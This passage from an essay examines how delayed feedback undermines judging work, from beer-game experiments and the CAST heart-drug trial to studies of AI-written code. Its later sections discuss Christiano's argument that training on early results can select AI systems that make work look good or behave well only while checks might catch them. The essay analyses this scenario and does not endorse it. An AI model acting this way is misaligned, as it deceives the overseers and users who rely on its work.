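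The model also assumes that losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices, so it leaves out workers who adapt to the check. Ryabchenko and colleagues can drop that assumption for learners who receive detailed feedback on how to improve each choice, but not yet for learners who see only the size of the loss. Most models also assume that every result arrives labelled with the decision it belongs to. *Bandit Online Learning with Unknown Delays* (Li, Chen and Giannakis, 2019) studies a learner who doesn't know which round a late loss came from. With a fixed delay, its guarantee on regret grows roughly in proportion to the delay rather than to the delay's square root. Another method might improve on that guarantee, but the comparison suggests why tracing a fault to its origin is worth the effort.

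### How people handle delay

These calculations assume a learner who never forgets a pending result, and people in experiments do much worse. In the beer distribution game, developed at MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case on backorder costs $1.00. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

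*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed games in which students and executives ordered beer to meet customer demand. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information available to the players. A single small rise in demand set off large swings in orders. Players ran short and ordered more, then ordered more again because the beer had not arrived. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying, and the late deliveries then left the players with too much beer.

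Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders to estimate how fully they accounted for beer they had ordered but not yet received. A player who accounted for all of it would score 1. The average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players scored above two-thirds. Sterman compared overlooking earlier orders to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once. Sterman used only 11 of the 48 games, because many of the others had errors in their handwritten records, so these 44 players may have been more careful than most.

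Uncertainty about demand cannot fully explain the swings in orders. The swings persisted even when Croson and Donohue told every player how likely each level of demand was (*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, 2006).

A principal can make the same mistake with accepted work. If a county corrects a drainage detail this year, inspectors will keep finding rust on bridges built before the correction. If the county overlooks when those bridges were built, it may conclude that the correction failed, change the design again, or dismiss an engineer who has already solved the problem.

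Ernst Diehl and Sterman tested the effect of delay more directly in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995). Each participant managed a simulated stock of goods while sales varied at random. The researchers varied how long decisions took to have an effect and how strongly the participants' own decisions fed back into sales. Performance got worse as the delay or the feedback increased, and in the hardest conditions many participants did worse than a rule that made no attempt to control the stock. Participants also changed how they made decisions surprisingly little when the delay grew.

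In both of these tasks, decisions took effect late. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, also studied late information. In experiments he reviewed in *Dynamic Decision Making* (1992), participants acted as fire chiefs and sent units to fight a simulated forest fire. When the units' reports arrived late, participants lost more of the forest, and practice did not remove the effect. They could have left more decisions to the unit leaders, who could see the fire, but late reports did not lead them to do so.

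However, Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that players of the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. A session takes about 90 minutes, so a player can see the consequences of a whole series of decisions and start again the same day. A principal who waits three years for each result can complete only three attempts in a decade if each attempt depends on the result of the last.

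### When experience makes judgement reliable

Experienced reviewers often rely on intuition when they cannot wait for results. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters and nurses, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

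Feedback delay undermines the second condition even where the first holds. Salty water corrodes steel predictably, so a bridge reviewer could in principle learn to recognise a bad drainage detail. But a reviewer who hears about rust fifteen years later, if at all, gets very little practice. The same person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives the example of psychotherapists, who see at once how a patient reacts to a remark but rarely find out which treatment works best in the long run. A code reviewer may likewise be very good at predicting which changes will pass the tests but much worse at predicting which will cause trouble in three years.

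Researchers seldom wait long enough to check forecasts about the distant future. An exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts.

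The results are somewhat encouraging for a principal, because expertise helped with one question even over long periods, and shorter-range results gave some indication of where long-range accuracy would last. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance than they would have on most political questions. The last 25-year forecasts also came due only in 2022, so a principal who waited for those scores before choosing an adviser would have been choosing among people who were 25 years older or had retired.

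### Track records of replaced models

The same problem arises much sooner with AI workers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about fifteen times if evidence about a piece of work took two years to arrive.

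The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the turnover, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI says a stricter test would moderately lengthen several of the leads. A principal can also keep using a model that has lost the lead, and whose record is known, for as long as the developer offers it, but would give up whatever newer models do better.

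Successive models from one developer, however, often share training methods and data, so one model's record may help predict the next one's performance. If fault rates vary little from one model to the next, the problem is close to the stochastic case, and old results remain useful. If each new model fails in new ways, the problem is closer to the adversarial case. Even if the models are similar, principals tend to give a more capable model harder tasks, and a good record on easy tasks may not apply to them.

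Researchers could test the reply by using an older model's record to predict its successor's fault rate on a fixed range of tasks, and publishing the prediction before any results arrive. They could make a second prediction from the new model's benchmark scores alone. If the first prediction repeatedly proved more accurate, the record would have carried over to the new model. Comparing models from the same developer with models from different developers would show how similar two models need to be for a record to carry over.

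To tell a fault rate of 2% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence, such a test would need about 2,300 pieces of work from each model, assuming that the faults are independent. Researchers would also have to wait out the delay again for every new model. A quicker version would give new models old tasks whose faults are already known, such as the 212 software cases that Patel and colleagues collected, and check whether related models leave the same faults. But a newer model's training data may include the repairs, so a good score might reflect memory more than skill.

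## Judging by early signs instead of final results

A principal who cannot wait years to learn a worker's fault rate usually judges by something available sooner. A county can measure how far a bridge deck bends on opening day, a clinic can count irregular heartbeats, and a software team can run tests before it accepts a change. An early sign is useful only to the extent that it predicts the final result, and the evidence that it does comes from past work, often by different workers.

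### What an early sign leaves out

Suppose a principal switches from one worker to another. Let *a* be the resulting change in the early sign, *b* the change in the final result that each unit of the sign brings about, and *c* any effect of the switch that does not pass through the sign. Then

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*.

The principal can measure *a* soon after the switch and estimate *b* from past records, but the early sign gives no information about *c*, the direct effect.

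A county might find that its bridges have lasted half a year longer for each millimetre less that their decks bent on opening day. If a new firm's decks bend four millimetres less, the county would expect its bridges to last two years longer. But suppose the firm stiffens its decks with a plate that traps salty water, which takes 20 years off a bridge's life. The new bridges would then last 18 years less than the old ones, even though they bend less on opening day.

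The estimate of *b* can also be wrong, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Perhaps the engineers who designed the county's stiffest decks were also its most experienced, and took more care over drainage. Stiffness would then predict a long life in the old records, but a firm that only made its decks stiffer would not make them last longer.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out both problems. Once you know the early sign, knowing which treatment a case received must not help you predict its final result. For the county, two decks that bend equally must have the same life expectancy, even if different firms designed them.

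### The heart drugs that worked on the sign

Patients who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. But early safety data had linked one of the drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, this concern led researchers to begin the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987.

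The trial enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried them on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked their heartbeats with a portable recorder. Only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, the early sign doctors hoped for, went on to the main trial. It randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo and compared their survival. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase and 1,727 (75%) had gone on to the main trial.

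That year the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. The final totals in NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
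| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference of 4.8 percentage points means about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs directly raised the risk of death by 4.8 points if suppressing the beats had no effect on survival, and by more if suppression helped. The final report could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

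Watching more early signs would not have helped much. Fainting, non-fatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups. A doctor who monitored all of these along with the extra beats would have seen a treatment that suppressed the beats and caused no obvious harm. The researchers found the harm because they compared deaths between randomly assigned groups, which they could do without a theory about what might go wrong. They then tested moricizine alone against placebo, and stopped that trial early too because more patients on the drug were dying.

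CAST proves that a plausible early sign can mislead, but one failure can't show how often this happens. The result may also apply to fewer patients than doctors have assumed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST studied people with recent heart attacks, who were at unusually high risk, and that doctors wrongly applied its result to people with quite different heart conditions.

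### Combining several signs

Several signs together may catch effects that any one of them would miss. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine them. It needs two sets of records. One comes from a new experiment, which shows who received the treatment and how the early signs turned out, but not yet the final results. The other is older and contains the same early signs together with the final results, but need not show who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

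1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the final result from the early signs and from background facts such as age.
2. Apply the formula to every case in the new experiment. The prediction for each case is its surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated cases from the average for the treated ones.

A simple linear formula predicts a treatment's effect on the final result by multiplying its effect on each early sign by that sign's weight and adding the products. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new coding tool will increase repair work over the next three years. In its older records, each fault reported in the first month was associated with six extra hours of later repair, and each 100 lines of duplicated code with four. Changes made with the new tool have on average 0.5 fewer early fault reports but 200 more duplicated lines. The predicted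 effect is −0.5 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 5 extra hours per change. A manager who looked only at fault reports would have predicted a saving of three hours per change.

The answer is right only if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness.* Treated and untreated cases in the experiment differ only by chance or in background facts that the records include. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy.* Prentice's condition holds for the whole set of signs, so the treatment has no effect on the final result except through them.
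- *Comparability.* Cases with the same signs and background have the same range of final results in the experiment as in the older records. The older records must also contain cases with similar signs.

A principal can secure only the first by design. Neither set of records contains the treatment, the signs and the final result together, and Athey and colleagues show that such data cannot prove the assumptions false. They had to derive the size of the possible error mathematically. If surrogacy fails but the other two assumptions hold, and there are no background facts to adjust for, then

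missed effect = average of gap(*s*) × *ρ*(*s*)(1 − *ρ*(*s*)) / [*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)].

Here gap(*s*) is the difference in final results between treated and untreated cases with the same signs *s*, *ρ*(*s*) is the share of those cases that were treated, and *ρ* is the share treated in the whole experiment. If the treatment doesn't change the signs, *ρ*(*s*) equals *ρ* for every *s*, so the fraction is 1 and the index misses the whole gap.

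At the other extreme, the signs may differ so sharply that they reveal who received the treatment. The fraction is then 0, but the prediction may still be wrong because the trial's patients aren't comparable to the people in the older records. In a trial like CAST, nearly all the patients with few extra beats might be on the drug. Predictions for them would have to rely on older records, in which people with few extra beats mostly had healthier hearts.

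If the final result can take any value, these formulas allow a true effect of any size. A principal can narrow the range by setting a limit. If the company in the example believes that the tool changes expected repair time by at most two hours between changes with the same early signs, the true effect lies between three and seven extra hours, provided the other assumptions hold. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines how the method fails when an unrecorded factor influences the outcomes, and proposes a modified version for such cases.

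### The California test

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a programme whose long-term effect researchers already knew. In the late 1980s, California ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), which helped people on welfare find work. Researchers followed the participants for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. The programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

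The team then set aside the long-term results for Riverside. They fitted a prediction formula to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. They tried to recover the 6.4 points using this formula and the early results from Riverside. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

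| Quarters of early results | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly double that result. Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, so the effect started large and then faded. The index accounted for the fading because the older records showed how early employment related to outcomes over nine years. For earnings, the six-quarter index was $239 and the naive estimate was $327.

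This is an impressive result, but the test was easier than most that a principal faces. The final result was average employment over 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. The early signs were also of the same kind as the final result, whereas a passing test is quite different from a maintainable program. And the team knew from the full data that six quarters were enough. With one quarter the index was far too low, and a principal in 1990 would have had no sure way to tell how many quarters to use. When the team checked surrogacy directly, using long-term results that such a principal would lack, early signs from three or fewer quarters clearly failed.

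Athey and colleagues accept that the surrogacy assumption may be doubtful in any single application. They propose a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers evaluating a similar programme later could rely on one of them.

Technology companies face the same problem, since most of their experiments last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a simple shortcut for estimating long-run effects, called an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that measure. For Riverside after six quarters, the right factor would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have calculated it from Riverside's own results until the nine years were over.

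In one commercial test, early data were useful for predicting the final result but of little use as a goal. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 paper, built an index from the learned link between early data and long-term revenue, then compared its predictions with the revenue that arrived over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. But a policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the existing policy.

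### When a new kind of worker breaks the link

Early signs can fail to predict final results when the new work differs from the old in a way the signs do not show. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser whose older records come from informative advertisements. People who clicked on them were usually interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts people without that interest, so a formula fitted to the older records predicts sales that never happen. Also counting the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error.

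AI workers may make many early signs less reliable guides to final results at once. Clear names, tidy code and a careful explanation take a human programmer effort, and someone who made that effort has probably thought about the problem. A language model can produce all three as easily for wrong code as for correct code, so these signs might go with worse final results than they did in human work. Final results could also be better than the early signs suggest, if AI workers are more thorough than people at dull tasks whose benefit appears years later.

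Suppose a company's records of human work show that 2% of the changes that passed tests and review caused trouble within three years. A new model's changes pass at the same rate, so the early signs look the same, but 6% of those accepted will cause trouble within three years. If the company accepts 2,000 of the model's changes a month, it will accept 72,000 during the 36 months it waits for the evidence. Based on the human records, it would expect 1,440 of these to be faulty, but the actual number would be 4,320.

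The company can fit a new formula only when it has final results for the new model's work, and by then it will probably be using another model. It could get a partial warning sooner by checking which work needed repairs within six months. If first-month signs predict those repairs much less well for the model than for people, there is little reason to trust the signs over three years. If they predict equally well, the company has some reassurance, but not about faults that take longer than six months to appear. Even signs that predict final results well can become less reliable once people start choosing work because it shows them. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses this danger.

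### AI-written code after it is accepted

Software teams usually have two early signs that a change is good. It passes the tests, and a maintainer merges it (accepts it into the project). The final result includes the faults users later encounter and the work the change creates for future programmers. The Pytest change that caused failures for conda users had passed its tests and review.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* is the largest study of what happens next. Its researchers searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (recorded changes) that carried an explicit trace of an AI assistant, such as the name of a bot account. They analysed 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 projects. For each commit, they ran static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the files before and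 after the change. They attributed a new warning to the commit if it appeared on a line the commit had changed, then checked whether the same warning was still present in the project's latest version.

The tools found 484,366 issues, all from 9.1% of the commits. Those commits introduced an average of about 17 issues each, and the tools detected no new issues in the rest. Of the issues, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness issues, such as using a name that the program never defines, and 4.7% were security issues. The AI-written commits removed slightly more existing code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

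The share of issues that survived hardly depended on their age. Of those introduced less than three months earlier, 21.3% were still present, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If maintainers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones should have remained. Perhaps they fix an issue within weeks or leave it alone. But the older commits may have come from different tools and projects, so this comparison isn't enough to confirm that. Individual cases vary a great deal. A maintainer of one popular project removed an undefined name after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin added a network request with no time limit to another project, and it was still there when the researchers checked.

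These numbers count warnings, which are themselves early signs. Many of the flagged issues will never cause a failure, and many real faults produce no warning because the code looks normal but gives a wrong answer. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real, and that the automatic check of whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time. The method also counts an issue as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, which may make survival look lower than it was.

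*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often code needed later changes, which is closer to the final result. The study followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by humans, from the same 100 projects and the same period, for at least six months each. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human files. From the fourth month, the gap narrowed. Over the whole study, the AI files had 181 bug fixes, or 0.36 per file, and the human files had 284, or 0.56 per file. Humans made 83% of the changes to the AI files.

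This may be good news for AI-written code, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly ever run. A file that nobody uses needs no bug fixes. Also, the software that sorted changes into bug fixes and other types was right only about 78% of the time.

An older study is less favourable. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, compared changes in 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, with changes over the same period in projects that had not. Development sped up sharply at first, but the gain did not last. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and those increases persisted. A manager who judged Cursor by its first weeks would have seen mainly the faster development.

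Stable rates can also hide a growing problem. If a team's output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 changes a month, and maintainers still merge 80% of them and later revert, or undo, 2% of those merged, the number of reverted changes doubles from 16 to 32 a month. If reviewers spend the same total time, each change gets half as much attention, and the revert rate might be flat only because they are missing more problems.

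Most of this research is weak in its comparison with human work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a closer comparison but has no results yet. The researchers will take problems that human programmers fixed before 2021, reset each project to its state just before the fix, and have AI agents solve the same problem without seeing the project's later history. They will then compare the two solutions using static analysis, and estimate whether poor design builds up faster over successive releases with agents than with humans. The plan draws on a collection of about 628,000 reported issues. Publishing the method in advance makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

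| Study | Human comparison | What may still make it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | None | Programmers often use AI without leaving a trace, so the researchers could not build a reliable human-only group |
| Sawada and colleagues | Human files from the same projects and period | Agents may have received easier or less important files |
| He and colleagues | Projects that did not adopt Cursor | Projects that choose a new tool may already be changing in other ways |
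| Coppola and colleagues (planned) | A human fix for the same problem | Models may have seen the human fix in training, and no users will run the agents' versions |

The results of Sawada and colleagues do not necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues. Code could have more warnings but fewer repairs because most warnings are harmless, or because the faults are real but nobody has found them yet. Six months is too short to tell, because security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average. Counting user-reported faults relative to how often each piece of code runs would distinguish the two explanations better than counting warnings or changes.

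### Documents that decay over many edits

When a worker edits the same document repeatedly over a long project, each edit may look fine while small errors accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage without waiting for someone to run into it. They gave AI models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original, so any difference between the two is damage.

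The 310 tests use real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each document went through ten round trips of two edits each. A separate scoring program for each field compared the contents and ignored harmless differences. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost about 50% of the content on average, and the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25%. Most of the damage came from occasional severe errors, which are easy to miss when checking a single edit. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. A model's success with code would therefore have given a principal poor grounds for trusting it with accounts.

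The experiment also shows how well an early score can predict a later one. The table gives the share of content that five of the models preserved. Its last column is a forecast that assumes each later round trip does the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Forecast for 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
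| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

Laban and colleagues emphasise that early scores can mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. Still, the top five models after two edits were also the top five after 20, so the early score was reasonable for picking a group of good models. It was much less useful for choosing between close rivals or estimating the eventual damage. For these five models, the simple forecast was too pessimistic by 7 to 25 points.

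Microsoft's follow-up note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, warns against reading the results as a measure of how well AI does ordinary work. The researchers designed the test to put models under stress, with little human checking between steps, and did not measure whether a model completed its task or satisfied a user. Commercial systems can add checks and specialised tools that reduce the damage. The four models tested with basic tools for reading files and running code did slightly worse with them, but Microsoft says this set-up does not represent a well-developed product.

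The main experiment tested only AI models, so it cannot show whether a human assistant would lose less after 20 edits of unfamiliar files. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by giving people the same documents and instructions. A principal can also use the method to find some faults the same day when the work has a natural reverse, such as converting a set of accounts to another format and back. But most delegated work, such as designing a bridge, has no reverse instruction that would recover a known original.

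## What selecting on early results rewards

A poor early indicator gives a principal a wrong estimate of the work. If the principal also uses it to decide which workers to keep or which behaviour to reward, whatever raises the indicator becomes more common, whether or not it improves the final result.

AI developers select on early results on a very large scale. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Training needs so many rewards that most have to arrive quickly.

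### Goals that trial and error can reach

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that trial and error works for goals that people can measure over short periods and fails for others. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. They can't learn by experiment how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding why a choice would lead to a good outcome. Christiano makes the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between making someone feel less uncertain and increasing what they know. Bob may see the effects of Alice's policies in ten years, but a crime that nobody reported may never become known.

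Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. In a simple model, each strategy's score is its real quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 strategies scores about 3.5 above average, of which about 1.8 is quality and 1.8 is error. The best-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 above average, with about 2.7 from each. Searching more widely therefore still finds better strategies, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the winner's score may be almost all error.

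People can respond by improving their measures, and Christiano thinks this will work for a while. He fears that correcting the measures will eventually become too complex for human reasoning and will depend on more trial and error towards some other measurable target. But in the discussion under the essay, he wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about.

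### The case for short, well-defined tasks

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI will be most useful where early evidence is good. They gave software, bridge designs and scientific papers as examples, because people can evaluate each on its own merits. But nobody can judge a company's or country's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expected an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

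One of their reasons is that intelligence helps less as a forecast looks further ahead. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules for a few days, but their advantage eventually disappears. Another is that training on distant rewards is difficult. If each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts at a ten-step task finish, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task do. Developers will therefore tend to train models on short tasks. People could keep making the strategic decisions themselves and ask an AI to explain each proposal by its effect on something they understand, such as revenue or market share.

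Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought AI would probably have its comparative advantage in short, well-scoped tasks, and that deliberately keeping AI to such tasks could significantly delay the point at which failures become fatal, though not indefinitely.

Barak and Edelman anticipated the objection that a bridge has to stand for decades, and answered that engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. Engineers can do this only for the loads they know about and remember to check. The designers of the I-35W bridge skipped a standard calculation, and De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet cabin made the cabin seem safer than it was. A bridge design can be finished quickly but may take a long time to judge, so it fits only half of what Barak and Edelman mean by a short-term task.

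Their argument about training is also dated. They wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers have since used it widely to train models on mathematics and programming. Most of that success has come on tasks that a computer can score quickly, which fits their prediction about where AI would improve.

### What happens when faults come to light later

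In a reply to the essay, Christiano described a business that wants an AI to write good code. The AI knows a great deal about programs, servers and users, but it is no better than a person at long-term planning. His argument has four steps:

1. The business can judge the code on paper, with the AI's explanation, or run it and see what happens in the first hour. Running it usually tells the business more, especially if the AI knows more than the reviewers, so competition pushes the business towards rewarding early results.
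2. Rewarding early results favours good code. It also favours code that makes the first hour look better than it was.
3. Much later, the business discovers some of the misleading cases, perhaps because users have stopped coming back. It trains the AI not to repeat them.
4. The known kinds of misleading behaviour become rarer. But a model that has stopped misleading people gets the same reward as one that misleads them only in ways the later check would miss.

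The late evidence might make the work honest, or it might only make bad work look good for longer. Christiano compares the second outcome to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples without learning the general rule. The training selected for an AI that avoided bad behaviour people would eventually notice, although the business wanted one that avoided all bad behaviour.

Selection can have this effect even if nobody trains a model on the late evidence. Christiano imagines a population in which 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term goals. The short-term systems take every early opportunity to look good, and later checks expose them. The long-term systems behave well for as long as the checks last, so a principal who drops the exposed systems keeps the long-term ones. The table assumes that each round of late checks exposes half of the remaining short-term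 systems and none of the long-term ones.

| Rounds of late checks | Short-term systems left, per 100 at the start | Long-term systems left | Long-term share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 11.9 | 5 | 30% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |

Christiano's example leaves out honest systems, which makes the result look worse than it has to be. Suppose that 90 of the 100 systems mislead people in ways the checks expose, five are honest, and five behave well only while someone might catch them. The checks remove nearly all of the 90 and leave the other ten. However often the principal repeats the same checks, the ratio of honest systems to opportunistic ones stays at one to one. If there had been 50 honest systems for every opportunistic one at the start, the systems left after the same checks would have been almost all honest. So the result depends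 on the starting ratio, which the principal cannot learn from these checks. A new kind of check, or one that covers a longer period, might tell the two kinds apart.

Christiano also described how long-term goals could appear without any late correction. A model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because poor performance would cause training to change that goal. Good performance is then weak evidence about the model's goal. He gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter, that simple fixes would not solve. For tampering with early evidence, he "wildly" guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

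Barak and Edelman argued that short-term training should not regularly produce a particular long-term goal unless pursuing that goal also helps with the training task. Their example is an AI that writes programs and the tests for its own future programs. They thought that if training rewards each task separately, nothing in it favours giving up reward on one task to do better on the next. They therefore saw no reason to worry that the AI would accept a low reward now for a faulty test that makes later tasks easier.

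### Whether leaks would raise the alarm

One commenter thought Christiano's scenario required an implausibly good cover-up, because even a superhuman AI would find it very difficult to hide every bad effect from customers, managers and regulators. In the commenter's view, some effects would leak out, people would be alarmed, and companies would act to protect their profits.

Edelman suggested that the disagreement might depend on who suffers the harm. Fossil fuels are hard to give up partly because other people suffer almost all the harm from the emissions. A company that uses an unreliable AI may itself be harmed, as it would be by a dishonest employee or careless accounts, and companies already spend money to avoid both. Another commenter expected society to suffer most of the harm, and compared the likely response with the overuse of antibiotics, where each user has a good reason to take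 the quick remedy.

Christiano accepted that tampering would probably cost companies money and cause annoyance. But he thought developers in many fields could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect profits. The leak would then prompt the kind of correction he warns about. *What failure looks like* adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

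An early failure is most useful when it leads someone to look for the cause. The first Comet crash was a clear warning, but the modifications that followed did not address the weakness in the cabin. When correcting an AI model, a principal might leave some known faults out of training, then check whether the correction fixed those too.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes the same difficulty in engineering generally. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. This works well in most fields, but only for problems that somebody sees. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The number can fall because the program has fewer errors, or because it reports fewer of them. In the second case, the executive sees an improvement, but customers have the same trouble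 as before and nobody fixes the unreported errors.

One reader replied to Wentworth that societies have learned to cope with this. Firms and governments consist of many people with different goals, and a badly run organisation can fail while its people find work elsewhere. This protects societies when failures are separate and survivable. The protection is weaker if many organisations rely on copies of the same model, because a firm that replaces a failed one may have the same fault.

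### From fast tasks to slow ones

A model trained only on tasks with quick results may still learn reasoning that it can apply where results take years, as Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in reply to *What failure looks like*. A system that understands the world does not need trial and error for every new task, much as people can learn new ideas from a few instructions. Ngo expected that a model would most naturally carry over a general habit of following instructions, which has no particular bias towards goals that are easy to measure.

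Christiano agreed that this might happen and called it an open empirical question, but he objected that the model has to generalize in two different ways. Predicting an event 1,000 minutes ahead after practising on 100 minutes means generalizing to a longer period, and anyone can score the prediction when the time is up. Moving from advice that Bob likes to advice that is good for Bob means generalizing from something measured to something that may never be measured. Success at the first does not imply success at the second. A model that has learned to do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly would get the same rewards in training as one that has learned to follow the spirit of the instruction, and either habit could extend to longer tasks.

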